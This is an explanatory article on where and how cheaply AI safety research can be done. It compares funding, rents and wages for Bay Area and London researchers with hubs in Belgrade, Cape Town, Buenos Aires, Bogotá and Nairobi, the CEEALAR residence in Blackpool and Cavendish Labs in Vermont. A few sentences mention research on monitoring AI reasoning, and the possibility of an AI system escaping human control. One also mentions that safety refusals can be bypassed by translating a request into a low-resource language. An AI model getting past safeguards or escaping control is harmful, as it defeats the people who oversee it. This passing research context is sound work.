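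Some organisations have closed for lack of money. Arkose, a charity that encouraged experienced machine-learning researchers to work on AI safety, spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. About half gave feedback straight after their first call, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement. Arkose applied to every major funder of this kind of work and several minor ones, received little or no explanation for the refusals, and shut down. The funders may have had good reasons, such as doubts about approaching senior researchers in this way. Arkose closed before most of the 2026 money arrived, so its closure is weak evidence of what a similar charity would face now.

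The field as a whole can afford Bay Area rents. Paying 500 independent researchers $150,000 each would cost $75 million a year, about 4% of what the 13 funders expect to give. But the funders that accept applications from individuals often have small budgets, and when a small fund supports a researcher in Berkeley, it has to forgo supporting someone else. The Transformative AI Fund, for example, expects to give about $4 million in 2026, which would support 26 people at $150,000 or 72 at $55,000.

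### Landlords and people who cannot move

Critics can also object that higher grants will end up with landlords. In a city that builds few homes, tenants with more money bid against one another for the same flats, and rents rise. But AI safety researchers are too few to raise rents much. The whole field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the 2025 tally, while Alameda County has more than 1.6 million residents. The AI companies employ many more people at much higher pay, and if they push rents up, grants will have to rise too. Even at today's rents, a two-bedroom home would take about $35,000 a year from a $150,000 grant.

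Higher grants also wouldn't attract people whose families tie them to another place, or those who don't want to live in the Bay Area. The participant who brought up Dallas might have moved to San Francisco if it had been a different sort of city. Supporters of concentration can reply that such people can visit. LISA has free places for short stays, and Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting organisation Metaculus, told Mox that his colleagues use its office a couple of times a month when they come to San Francisco. London is also an option for people who can't get an American visa.

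Supporters of concentration could go further and accept losing some people. If a few exceptional researchers produce most of the valuable work, bringing them together may matter more than including everyone. Fox and colleagues consider a version of this idea, in which the best researchers all take jobs at companies and don't need LISA. They reply that companies neglect many lines of research and that it is hard to predict which will succeed. It is also hard to predict which newcomers will be exceptional, and being free to move to Berkeley is poor evidence that someone will be.

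## The case for hubs in cheaper cities

A hub in a cheaper city could reach people who can't or won't move to Berkeley, even with a grant. Supporters also expect the same donations to fund more researchers there, because researchers' pay tends to follow local wages.

Buenos Aires illustrates the difference. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), a community group founded in 2024, budgets $3,000 a month for a senior full-time organiser, according to its *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow*. Four such organisers would cost $144,000 a year, slightly less than the $150,000 that Thomas Larsen proposed for one independent researcher. BAISH says a research scholarship in the city pays $600 a month for 20 hours a week, equivalent to $1,200 for full-time work. MATS fellows receive $5,000 a month plus housing.

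These savings mostly apply to people who already live there. A 2026 fellowship in Cape Town recruited worldwide and offered accommodation plus $3,000 a month, two and a half times the Argentine rate, according to UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025). To attract people who have offers from London or Berkeley, a hub has to pay more than local wages, so it saves mainly on rent.

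### Three professors for $150,000

In the boldest version of the wage argument, an organiser in the 2023 discussion of grants claimed that $150,000 would pay three top Eastern European professors, and thought they would be happy with the money. The organiser's group was tentatively considering opening research hubs away from the most expensive cities for this reason.

Another participant thought such professors could already get $50,000 a year if they applied. The participant added that they would be much cheaper to support if they could direct their own research, because the field is short of mentors and managers. Professors are used to working without a supervisor, though those new to AI safety might still need help choosing a problem.

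The participant who had brought up Dallas doubted that low offers would work for long. A professor might accept one to stay near family, to keep their independence, or because they saw the pay cut as charity. But a funder could not count on skilled people accepting far less than they could earn elsewhere.

The organiser answered that people in Eastern Europe usually can't find such well-paid work, because others nearby will do the same job for less. AI safety jobs also tend to allow remote work, and the organiser thought they had a better culture than most universities.

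Both may be right, but about different people. A mathematician in Belgrade may have no better offer than a university salary, while a machine-learning engineer there can work remotely for a foreign company. Remote work makes AI safety jobs more attractive to people in cheap cities, but it also lets other employers compete for those people. The wage argument is strongest for academics whose skills technology companies don't want, but neither side gave an example of a professor who had accepted such an offer.

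The organiser thought many capable people in the region hadn't heard of the research problems or of what the work paid. A local group that talks to universities might attract people who don't know the job exists, which a higher salary won't do. This is part of the case for having an office.

### An office for people who already live nearby

An engineer in Denver who is considering a move into AI safety could go to an event at a local office and meet people who had made the change. Remote employees could work there instead of at home, attend seminars and perhaps concentrate better. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists these benefits and predicts that new organisations in the office would create local jobs, which would help more engineers switch. It adds that a field spread over more cities would be less prone to groupthink.

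The essay also lists reasons not to open more hubs. The people who could set one up well have other valuable things to do, and a new hub might draw researchers away from places where they would work better. It is also hard to justify paying for an office before there is a local community to use it, but a community struggles to grow without an office.

One reader suggested judging each city by how much is already happening there, and thought a Boston hub was long overdue while Seattle should wait until more was happening there. Starting small also helps, because a small space needs only a few regulars to be useful. Montreal, one of the cities the essay named as lacking a hub, got a shared space on 1 May 2026, according to Horizon Omega's *Ω Labs is open in Montréal* (2026). It has room for 8 to 10 people to work and 20 to attend an event.

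A more ambitious answer is to send someone to start the community. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, an August 2026 proposal by CalEA, suggests paying experienced founders, or "free agents", to spend three to six months in a city without a hub. They would work from a common playbook on finding a venue, running courses and organising events. A local person, who could draw a competitive local salary, would own the new organisation from the beginning, so the founder would have nothing to hand over on leaving. The founder would then move to another city and keep advising the first hub every week or two.

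CalEA wants to create at least four hubs in a year. Each should run fellowships with at least ten graduates and regular events that at least ten people attend. Living costs are only one of nine suggested criteria for choosing a city. Seoul is a candidate because of South Korea's chip industry and technical talent, Kyiv because of the use of AI in the war, and Jakarta because Indonesia is large and influential. Tbilisi is a more practical choice because many foreigners can live there for a year without a visa.

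The evidence for the idea comes from Singapore and Lisbon, where people from abroad founded hubs with local partners. CalEA started the Lisbon hub and found that many interested people were already there but had nothing to join. That may be true of other cities, but it's hard to tell from two successes how often such attempts fail. CalEA thinks the programme would be worthwhile even if only half the hubs survived, and accepts that perhaps only four to six cities need one.

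A critic of the proposal replied that starting a hub takes local knowledge and contacts, and that existing support programmes could expand to give local organisers the same advice. The plan does rely on a local owner for those contacts. Whether a founder also has to be there in person depends on how much time the local owner has. An owner with a full-time job would need someone to find a venue and run a course, as well as advice by video call.

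### Belgrade

Dušan Nešić, who founded Serbia's effective altruism group, opened an AI safety office in Belgrade in August 2023 with only three months of funding from one donor, which left the project seriously short of time. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many AI safety donors belong to it.) The office had three rooms above a coffee shop and cost about €550 a month with utilities, because the landlords supported the project and kept the rent low. Desks were free. The group was looking for a second donor to complete its minimum funding request of about $30,000, and it hoped to offer housing later.

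Belgrade's main advantage was its entry rules. *AI Safety Hub Serbia Official Opening* explains that Russian and Chinese citizens could enter without a visa for up to 30 days, as often as they liked, so they could stay indefinitely by taking a monthly bus trip to Bosnia, about two hours away. Nešić knew people who had done this for about seven years. Citizens of most Western countries could stay for 90 days in any 180. Nešić said visitors could work from Serbia and open a bank account without a residence permit, though the rules he cited concern only the length of stay. When someone asked why the hub wasn't in Budapest, Prague or Lisbon, he replied that people with weaker passports found all three equally hard to enter.

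According to Belgrade AI Safety's *AI Safety Serbia Hub office space for frugal AI safety researchers*, some early guests wanted to work near the European Union but had to spend time outside it because of visa limits on British and Russian citizens. Others signed up because medical care was much cheaper in Serbia.

In October 2023 the office began charging €150 a month for a desk. Four tenants paying in full would have covered the rent, utilities and a weekly cleaner. Nešić hoped to have about five people there at any time, but some months later the office had one full-time user and one new researcher, and he called the lack of further sign-ups underwhelming.

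Over the first ten months a handful of researchers visited, including people from the research organisation Timaeus and from PIBBSS, which runs a fellowship for scientists from other fields. Some stayed a week and others about two months. Two planned events and another visit did not take place. One researcher worked there on most days. With one regular user, a €550-a-month office costs about as much per person as a £450 hot desk at LISA in London.

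The office had some successes. One user applied to MATS while working there and was later being considered for a job at Timaeus, and another went on to the PIBBSS fellowship. A group drafting an AI safety law for Serbia met there about once a month. Nešić found that academics and politicians took him more seriously once he had an office to offer. Any of these people might have done as well without the office, but its rent totalled less than €6,000.

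In 2024 the rent money ran out and Nešić covered the shortfall himself. He had a full-time job and two board positions, and one other volunteer helped for a few hours a month. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for community projects, supported the Serbian group's other work but not the office. Austin Chen of Manifund contributed another $1,100 but worried that small grants would keep the office open without it ever attracting enough people to be valuable.

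Chen had been unsure from the start whether new hubs were better than a few large ones. Nešić broadly agreed, and said he would not have started one in Serbia without some existing interest and an extremely cheap office. Fixed Point, a space in Prague for the same community, had closed by then, and as far as Nešić knew, his office was the only one of its kind left in Europe outside Britain.

The hub, which had renamed itself Belgrade AI Safety, then asked for money to pay a half-time manager and planned a month of joint work and hackathons for 20 to 30 people in spring 2025. It is unclear whether that month went ahead or whether the office stayed open past 2024. Cheap rent and easy entry were not enough to fill the desks, but nobody tried the same office with a paid organiser.

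Nešić also saw the office as insurance. If it had existed in 2022, Russian and Ukrainian researchers could have gone there while they looked for somewhere permanent. A year's rent was about €6,600, which is not much for a refuge, but hosting more than a few people would also require housing and staff.

### Cape Town

A hub planned for Cape Town in 2022 never opened. Local organisers proposed renting part of a commercial co-working space for six months, with room for about 25 people from across the effective altruism movement. They would have given priority to people from poorer countries without a hub and to those who wanted to escape a dark northern winter. If the trial went well, they imagined an office for 75 to 100 people by 2035.

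One of the organisers later explained why it had not happened. Projects like this needed several staff, and the organiser did not have time to run one. A fellowship in Mexico City was aimed at roughly the same people at the same time, with a strong team and a more established regional community. Less money was also available after FTX collapsed. Before trying again, the organiser wanted to know whether similar gatherings in Prague, Mexico City and Zanzibar had been worth their cost.

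Others questioned the choice of city. Someone who had helped launch a pan-African start-up incubator in Cape Town said the location had been good for the team's lives but bad for its mission, because successful companies from Cape Town tended to expand to Britain or the United States, while those that spread across Africa more often began in Nigeria. Another commenter replied that offices in Lagos were expensive to run because power cuts there could last up to 20 hours a day. Cape Town's foreign connections are probably an advantage for a hub that brings in researchers and mentors from abroad.

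AI Safety South Africa built its community from small local meetings. It ran two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each. At its *Community Update*, held when the group was called AI Safety Cape Town, members described tests they were developing for the British government's AI institute to measure what AI systems can do on their own. That meeting and a similar one about the group's work in 2025 each drew 15 people. AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* lists $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from the British institute for research on testing AI. The group therefore had staff, local members and funded research before it tried to attract people from abroad.

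Cape Town also has a shared office on Kloof Street, offered by the Cape Institute for Safe AI, a non-profit that runs courses, fellowships and events. The institute expects members to contribute, for example by working on joint projects or volunteering at events. This should help to get members talking to one another rather than just using the free desks.

From January to April 2026, AI Safety South Africa ran the first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, and how to prevent harmful interactions between them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten fellows took part, from countries including South Africa, Sudan, China, India and Brazil. The organisers wanted 12 to 15 fellows so that each would have more colleagues and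 contacts, but at about $20,500 per fellow, they had at first raised enough for only six.

More than 1,000 people applied and about one in 100 got in, compared with about one in 18 at MATS in summer 2026. The acceptance rate was low partly because the programme was so small, so it doesn't mean the fellows were better than those at MATS. But the number of applicants does show that many people will apply to a programme in a cheaper city if it offers a stipend and well-known mentors. The mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and other institutions, nearly all of them far from Cape Town.

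The fellows presented their work to more than 80 guests at the University of Cape Town. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low had built Habermolt, a tool for studying whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a debate with other agents. Omer Abead had designed a test of whether agents know when it is appropriate to pass on private information. Akash Kundu had studied how similarity between agents can lead them to cooperate.

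These are respectable results for three months. The fellowship showed that a team in Cape Town could recruit, house and supervise an international group. Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, went further and said it proved that the city could host world-class programmes. It is too early to know whether the research will be influential or how many fellows will stay in the field.

The fellowship also brought some local contacts. On 27 March its fellows took part in a workshop at Stellenbosch University that the university's Policy Innovation Lab hosted with AI Safety South Africa. The University of Cape Town, a partner in the fellowship, has a centre called the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security.

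The African Hub, which opened in September 2025, is a university project with a three-year programme, rather than a shared office for independent researchers. The UCT AI Initiative, a university centre, leads the project and runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, using Canadian and British development funding. The initiative lists 15 places for honours students, who take an extra year after a first degree, four for master's students and one for a doctoral student. These places give people in Cape Town a way into the subject without having to win a fellowship.

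A larger international programme was due to follow in November 2026, when PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, planned to start hosting about 20 researchers in Cape Town for its first winter fellowship, which runs until February 2027. The fellowship is aimed mainly at people who have or are close to finishing doctorates in subjects such as neuroscience, mathematics and philosophy. Fellows were to receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. PIBBSS held its summer 2026 fellowship in London, so it will soon be able to compare the same programme in an expensive city and a cheaper one.

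### Buenos Aires, Bogotá and Nairobi

Buenos Aires probably has the strongest AI safety community in Latin America. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of the region's work on catastrophic risks, describes the city's group, BAISH, as the largest and most established. Its members have published research on whether people can monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning, and on using debates between AI systems to help humans supervise them. Much of this work began in weekend hackathons.

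BAISH has 16 volunteers and more than 250 people in its WhatsApp group, and 50 to 80 people come to its monthly events. Its scholarship programme supported six people in the second half of 2025 and was due to take 15 in its next round. Small grants had paid for everyday expenses but could not cover salaries, so the directors donated money to hire part-time staff. In 2026 BAISH received $27,000 from grantmaking.ai, the amount it had estimated for one and a half senior posts for six months.

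In 2026, an organiser with no hackathon experience set up a temporary hub in Bogotá in six weeks. It was one of 17 sites for a weekend competition run by the research organisation Apart. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* gives the cost as about $3,430, or $104 per person, including a rented house and seven meals for 33 people. Apart paid separately for judging and prizes, and the organiser was unpaid.

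Twenty-five of the 33 participants at the Bogotá hub submitted a report, although most had never done AI safety research before. Six of the hub's 11 projects were in the top fifth of the 216 entries, as were three of seven from Buenos Aires, three of 14 from Cape Town and two of 14 from Bengaluru. Bogotá had mentors available all weekend, which may have helped. The scores compare weekend projects with one another, so they don't show how any of these teams would do against full-time researchers.

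The organiser had received 179 applications and concluded that time was scarcer than talent or money, because all the work had to be done on evenings and weekends around a full-time job. The organiser had an interest in saying so, since they were asking for funding to do the work full time, but Belgrade, the first Cape Town plan and BAISH all ran into the same shortage. Desks and meals cost less in cheap cities, but someone still has to find users, advise them and keep them coming back. An organiser's salary may therefore be a better use of a small grant than more office space.

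Nairobi's ILINA Program instead concentrates on a small number of Africans who want to work on risks from AI. Its junior fellowship was open to applicants in early 2026, with tracks in governance and technical research. ILINA's funding appeal, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, proposes a stipend of $12,000 per fellow to match what other fellowships on AI risk pay. This supports the Dallas participant's point that offers have to compete. Once people in Nairobi can apply to programmes in London or Cape Town, local wages no longer determine what a fellowship in Nairobi should pay.

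Condor Camp, which Brazilians founded, and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City have also closed. They were Latin America's two best-known routes into the field. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* attributes the closures to a shortage of senior researchers and permanent institutions, and estimates that Open Philanthropy, the main donor, gave the region roughly $800,000 in all. With so few donors, a programme can close because one of them refuses to fund it.

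### Whether cheaper hubs should choose their own research

Some founders of hubs outside the rich countries think that doing the same research as Berkeley at a lower price would waste their main advantage. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes three approaches. Researchers can join foreign institutions and work on existing problems, build separate AI systems and institutions at home, or adapt foreign methods to questions that matter locally. The survey favors the last approach and argues that the results would be useful elsewhere too.

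Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a set of harmful requests in English and Portuguese aimed at different minority groups. They found that how often a model refused could change sharply depending on which group the request targeted. Safety training also tends to work less well in languages with little training data, and fixes made in English often fail to carry over. A malicious user anywhere can exploit these gaps by translating a request. Native speakers are best placed to find these failures, though they could also do so from London or Berkeley. Living in the region matters more for research on how people there use and misuse AI.

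Jonathan Shock, who leads the University of Cape Town (UCT) AI Initiative, said at the launch of the African Hub that work on AI safety had focused on threats to human existence and paid far less attention to peace and security in African societies. iAfrica reports that he mentioned election disinformation, surveillance and effects on jobs. Chinasa Okolo, the keynote speaker, said that Western approaches often left out the experience of people in poorer countries. The UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists the hub's plans, which include tools to detect disinformation in African languages, research on AI-related violence against women, and more computing power for local researchers.

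A donor who wants to prevent a global catastrophe may not regard all of this as AI safety. If a future AI system escapes human control, people in Cape Town and California face the same danger, and the most useful research may be the same in both places. Some critics of the field argue instead that talk of catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, and that a hub in Africa or Latin America would make this worse if it copied Berkeley's priorities.

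Some research fits both sets of priorities. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* points to "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose influence over the economy and government bit by bit as AI makes them less necessary. Countries that depend on foreign technology already worry about something similar, and the Cape Town fellowship included the subject. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* invites projects on how African governments should regulate AI, how European law will affect poorer countries, and what threats are specific to those countries, particularly harms that could not occur without the most advanced AI.

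Funders strongly influence which of these questions a hub works on. AI Safety South Africa wants to make Cape Town a cheaper alternative to British and American hubs and to shape an African research agenda. Its fellowship mostly followed the research priorities of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which provided much of the money, although donors could pay for fellows to work on other subjects. The African Hub, with money from development agencies, could choose problems that AI safety donors rarely fund. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* adds that local universities are wary of groups that depend on American donations, because the universities don't want to look like branches of someone else's project. That makes it harder for a hub to become a permanent part of a university, which is what the region most needs, according to the survey.

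## The case for free or subsidised housing in a cheap town

Most hubs in cheaper cities offer researchers a desk but no housing. A residential hub provides both, in a building its founder buys or rents where property is cheap, so residents don't need a grant large enough to pay city rent. People with no grant can come too, which matters most for newcomers who haven't yet done work that would persuade a funder to support them.

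The main example is the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR) in Blackpool, which opened in 2018 as the EA (effective altruism) Hotel. In 2023 CEEALAR told funders that six months there cost $4,500 per person, so the money for one $45,000 grant would support ten people. The comparison is not exact, because residents still need money for everything besides food and housing. But a funder who can't tell which of ten newcomers will do well may prefer to support all ten.

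A commenter on CEEALAR's *Celebrating 2023* (2024) who had stayed at CEEALAR with the research group Orthogonal said that many capable young people need a year or two to learn the necessary skills. These people have no achievements to show a funder, and they need food, housing and company more than a full salary. The commenter added that grantmakers often lack the staff to handle many small grants, and that CEEALAR could do that work for them.

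### A hotel for £130,000

Blackpool lost much of its holiday trade when foreign travel became cheaper. Many hotel owners couldn't get permission to turn their buildings into homes, so most of these hotels stood empty and, according to the EA Hotel, became some of the cheapest property in the developed world. Greg Colbourn, an effective altruist who had made money from cryptocurrency, bought one with 17 bedrooms for £130,000.

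Colbourn set out his plan in *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*. A landlord who wanted a 7% annual return on the purchase price would have charged 17 tenants about £45 a month each. With bills, food and a small allowance, Colbourn estimated that each resident could cost as little as £5,700 a year. He thought living costs were about twice as high in Manchester, an hour's drive away, and about four times as high in London. He paid for the first year himself.

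He wanted to attract people who would otherwise lose time to jobs they took only to pay the bills. They could stay for up to two years to study, do research or start an organisation, and only had to pledge to work towards doing the most good they could. Staff would cook, clean and do the laundry, which he thought would save each resident an hour or two a day. He could do without detailed applications because he expected few people to want to live in Blackpool. He thought one major success would make the whole project worthwhile.

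### Who can stay, and for how long

CEEALAR is now a charity. It has expanded into the building next door, which Colbourn donated, and can host up to 30 people. In spring 2026 it offered subsidised places to people working on AI safety, other global catastrophic risks or the long-term future, and asked for no credentials. Depending on their means, residents paid between nothing and £900 a month for food and a private or shared bedroom. They took turns cooking vegan dinners, and a few also received a stipend. Other guests could stay for £30 a night or more, which helped to fund the subsidised places.

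A researcher who keeps £2,740 a month from a £40,000 grant would have £1,840 left even after paying £900 a month for housing, food and a desk. Most subsidised residents enter Britain without a visa or on an ordinary visitor visa, so they avoid the Global Talent visa's charges but can usually stay for only six months.

A first stay at CEEALAR lasts up to six weeks. Residents can then apply for extensions of up to three months each, normally to a total of one year. CEEALAR has published two versions of the rules for extensions. Under the *Extension policy*, a resident gets a first extension mainly by fitting in and not being disruptive, a second by working productively, and a third by planning what to do next. *Extend your stay* sets stricter conditions, including measurable progress and evidence of outside interest, such as job interviews or collaborations.

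The short first stay makes it less risky to admit someone without a track record. CEEALAR's managers see residents every day and can decline to extend a stay that isn't going well, whereas a funder that gives a newcomer a lump sum may learn little until the grant ends.

### The turn to AI safety

The hotel originally welcomed people working on any cause that effective altruists considered important, and in 2023 a third to a half of its guests typically worked on AI safety. That year CEEALAR narrowed its aim to global catastrophic risks, which over 95% of recent applicants were already working on. Colbourn said the change mainly reflected who was applying and who was likely to fund the project. A former guest who worked on global health was disappointed. Another reader thought a narrower purpose would help funders judge the project and would attract people who wanted colleagues with the same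 interests.

In autumn 2024 CEEALAR began its first "AI Winter", a season of AI safety workshops and research due to last until the end of January. It had two staff and some volunteers to run the season alongside their usual work.

Colbourn stepped down as director in July 2025 to campaign against the development of AI more capable than people, but remained a trustee. Attila Ujvari, a manager with experience in the US Army, business and non-profits, replaced him. That October Colbourn advertised a second free house next door. *Pause House, Blackpool* (Colbourn, 2025) offers a room, food and up to £50 a week to people who spend at least 20 hours a week pushing for a pause in AI development. Pause House is for campaigners, but it also replaces a salary with cheap housing.

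### What residents have achieved

In the hotel's first 17 months, residents spent a total of about 7,600 days there, or roughly 21 person-years. The EA Hotel (2019) counted two published papers, 46 posts on two online forums, 18 completed course modules and three new projects that might grow from that period. That is little research for 21 person-years, but many residents had come to study. According to the EA Hotel, residents surveyed earlier in 2019 reported being 2.2 times as productive on average.

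CEEALAR and Ujvari's *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, a fundraising appeal from 20 November 2025, gives more recent figures. CEEALAR had hosted 66 grantees, its term for residents with subsidised places, so far that year. This was 36% more than in 2024, which was a poor year, and 10% more than the 60 people it hosted in 2023.

In its appeal, CEEALAR also reports that residents were 106% more productive than they would otherwise have been. It doesn't explain how it calculated this, but the figure probably comes from the survey that all guests have to complete when they leave. If so, the average resident believed they had done just over twice as much work as they would have done elsewhere.

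That is believable for someone who would otherwise have had a full-time job and studied in the evenings. Free housing in any town would give that person many more hours, so the figure is weak evidence about the benefits of Blackpool or the people there. People who can already work full time on research probably gain less. CEEALAR's *Our Alumni* quotes one former guest who estimated at least eight extra productive hours a week, about a fifth of a normal working week. Residents who hope to stay longer also have a reason to give high estimates, because CEEALAR's stricter rules require them to show that they are producing substantially more than they would elsewhere.

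CEEALAR also says 89% of survey respondents considered it more impactful than EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference. This result is even less informative, because a stay of several weeks or months can easily have more impact than a conference that lasts a few days.

What guests do after they leave is better evidence. In 2023 a potential donor asked how many successful projects would not have happened without CEEALAR. Its operations manager replied that, of about 200 past guests CEEALAR knew something about, at least half were still working on causes that effective altruists favour. He said at least a third of that half, or more than 30 people, could not have started or continued this work without CEEALAR. About ten people, including an engineer at DeepMind, had jobs he considered high-impact. His reply is on the Manifund page where Colbourn (2025) later posted the roof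 appeal.

The manager apologised for the lack of concrete data. The pandemic and staff turnover had disrupted CEEALAR's contact with former guests, which it had only recently begun to restore. His estimate that a third had no alternative is therefore a guess, but it matters because the case for CEEALAR depends on helping people who would otherwise have given up or never started. A later survey found that 80% of respondents were working in effective altruism, most of them on AI safety, but CEEALAR does not say how many former guests replied. Its trustees think a reasonable target is for 50% of residents to go on to develop careers that benefit the public.

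CEEALAR considers ML4Good its strongest success. ML4Good runs short, intensive courses in AI safety, and two CEEALAR residents, Nia and George, launched its British branch in 2023. CEEALAR says they had worked in banking and technology and had been involved in effective altruism only as volunteers. They met in Blackpool and won funding while they lived there. One of them later co-founded ML4Good as a separate organisation. By late 2025 it had an 18-month grant to run 18 courses. ML4Good already ran courses in other countries before the British branch, so CEEALAR can't take credit for the original idea. But it's plausible that Nia and George would not have met or left their old careers without CEEALAR.

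Other residents have made similar moves. Bryce, who had run a filmmaking business, got funding to manage Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group that builds resources for the field. Seamus, an academic physicist, had a paper accepted at a workshop on responsible language models. Someone else won a large grant for work on food security after hearing about it from other guests, who were all applying. These cases show how a shared house can help, but CEEALAR chose them because they went well. For 2026 it planned to follow up with former residents six, 12 and 24 months after they left. It would learn more by also tracking applicants it had turned away, since some of them probably entered the field anyway.

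### Four months of money

CEEALAR has had trouble raising money for most of its existence. In 2019 it ran out of money, although it was spending only about £5,700 a month. In 2023 its largest donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, declined to support it again. With less than four months of money left, CEEALAR tried to raise £25,000 over the winter but missed the target.

In 2024 CEEALAR came within about a month of running out of money. An emergency grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund rescued it, and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund then paid for another year. Sasha Cooper, a former trustee, said fundraising had taken up a large share of the staff's and trustees' time and made it very hard to plan improvements.

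Cheap property has not made the place cheap to run. CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2022/23* (2023) shows spending of about £196,000, including £83,000 on wages, £22,000 on repairs and £22,000 on light, power and heating. Repairs and energy together cost about a third of the hotel's purchase price in one year, though by then the charity was also using the building next door. Colbourn was still working as director without pay, and the job became full-time and paid when Ujvari took over.

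CEEALAR has also had many empty beds. Its average occupancy was 56% in the year to October 2024, against a target of 80%, according to its *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024). The trustees partly blamed a lack of money, but demand may have been low too. In 2024 CEEALAR aimed for five to 12 applications a month, or 60 to 144 a year, having hosted 60 people the year before. By contrast, the Cape Town fellowship had more than 1,000 applicants for ten places.

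In August 2025 CEEALAR's trustees thought they had enough money to operate until the middle of 2026. By November they had only enough for about four months, until roughly March. Some building improvements made in the meantime may explain part of the difference. The original roof of the 19th-century building was also at risk of collapse, and CEEALAR asked donors for £30,000 to repair it, nearly a quarter of what the hotel had cost in 2018.

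The appeal's larger figures are inconsistent. CEEALAR gave its full budget for 2026 as £270,000 but said it was £330,000 short, which it described as about 90% of its projected budget. That would imply a budget of about £367,000, but adding the cost of the roof to the £270,000 gives only £300,000. CEEALAR may have included money for reserves, since it wanted to build up 18 months of runway, but it does not explain the difference.

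Even the lower budget of £270,000 was 63% more than the roughly £166,000 CEEALAR spent in the year to October 2024, according to Charity Commission records in *Financial history*. The new budget was meant to cover a fellowship, two long hackathons and more room for guests, as well as normal running costs.

CEEALAR survived past March 2026. It was still taking applications that spring, and the volunteers behind AISafety.com, a directory of resources for the field, planned a free four-day hackathon there for September. It evidently found more money or spent less than it expected. Little of any extra money came through Colbourn's Manifund page. By May the page showed $3,226 in donations, some from 2024, though people could also give directly. It is unclear whether CEEALAR has repaired the roof or started the planned fellowship.

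### Open-ended stays or a fellowship

The fellowship was a change from Colbourn's original plan. CEEALAR wanted to bring in 10 to 15 people at a time for three months, with mentors, talks and shared milestones, while continuing to host people with their own projects. In its November 2025 appeal, it asked readers which kind of stay it should put first.

One supporter thought that a structured programme would undermine CEEALAR's purpose. Plenty of fellowships already exist, but few places let people work without constantly having to impress funders. A researcher may need months to find out whether an unusual idea is good, and some people changing careers need time before they know what to work on. Some residents will waste their time, but if places are cheap, a few great successes can make up for that. On this view, CEEALAR should keep costs low and admit as many people as it can. Cooper also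 thought that giving up open-ended stays would lose much of what CEEALAR adds, but accepted that it might have to do what funders would pay for.

The people who favoured more structure worried about residents who drift. Gergo, a friend of Ujvari's, thought the need for structure depended on how well someone could direct their own work. People already working full time on a project would gain little from a programme, but younger people and career changers might benefit. CEEALAR agreed, and said that funders found subsidised housing for self-directed people "vague and hard to evaluate". A fellowship with a fixed length and measured results would be easier to fund.

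Colbourn had seen some evidence for both views before the hotel opened. He had put off work for most of his doctorate, but spent some of that time learning about 3D printing, which later became his business. On the other hand, he had been impressed by how hard people worked at a ten-day AI safety camp in Gran Canaria, and thought this was partly because they had to present their results at the end.

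Chris Leong, a former resident, thought CEEALAR would learn more by trying a fellowship, since it had already run open-ended stays for years, but he didn't want it to become a copy of MATS. Others saw nothing wrong with a copy, because MATS turns away most applicants and a similar programme in Blackpool would let some of them show what they could do. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, offered resources and accreditation to anyone who wanted to start such a programme there, and Ujvari said he would get in touch.

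Nobody in this discussion had data on which kind of stay produces better results. CEEALAR could probably offer both without turning many people away, because it had about 20 residents at a time in a building for up to 30. A small fellowship would fill most of the empty places, although CEEALAR (2025) said it needed more common space before it could host more people comfortably. The greater danger is that funders will pay only for the fellowship. The people CEEALAR was set up to help, those with no track record and an unusual project, would then have to compete for places on another selective programme.

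### Living with colleagues

Colbourn expected some problems from putting strangers with demanding projects in one building. He thought people who were behind with their work might hide in their rooms to avoid questions at dinner, or distract everyone else, and that some might stay on while doing very little. He proposed a code of conduct, procedures for settling disputes, and the power to remove people for abuse or severe conflict. He also thought an occasional outside guest might stop the community from becoming too insular.

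Gergo raised the issue again in 2025, saying that donors might worry about problems between people who live and work together. He knew of no serious incident at CEEALAR and noted that the living and working areas were well separated. In 2023 the operations manager said that CEEALAR had a better record than some other effective altruist communities. Most of its serious failures had affected staff, several of whom had burned out. These assurances come from a friend of the director and an employee, and guests may not have reported every problem.

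The way CEEALAR decides on extensions could discourage complaints. A resident's home, desk and meals all depend on the same managers, who watch how each person works and gets along with others. This daily contact helps CEEALAR judge newcomers, but it gives someone having a bad month little privacy. Under the looser rules, the main condition for a first extension is not being disruptive, so a resident who has a dispute with a manager or a popular housemate could reasonably worry about losing their home if they complained. An outside person who handled complaints and had no say over extensions would reduce this risk.

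Living in a shared house can also be good for people. Former guests describe feeling calmer, eating better and making friends, and one came when they were unexpectedly between projects. CEEALAR planned to offer referrals for mental health support in 2026. But guests who depend on the house for both company and work lose both when they leave.

### A research house in rural Vermont

Cavendish Labs, partly inspired by CEEALAR, tried a different version of the model in Cavendish, a small town in Vermont. Its founders planned to live and work on separate floors of one building, and to study AI alignment, ways to prevent pandemics, and cheap tests for viruses. Whereas CEEALAR mostly hosts people with unrelated projects, Cavendish Labs was to be a single research institute, with visiting scholars in summer and autumn.

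Cavendish Labs chose Vermont because some of the founders had enjoyed living there during the pandemic, it was beautiful, and it had one of the lowest costs of living in the country. They found a place for the summer at a monthly rent of less than $1 per square foot. At that rate, 600 square feet would have cost under $600 a month, roughly a quarter of the rent on a one-bedroom home in Alameda County.

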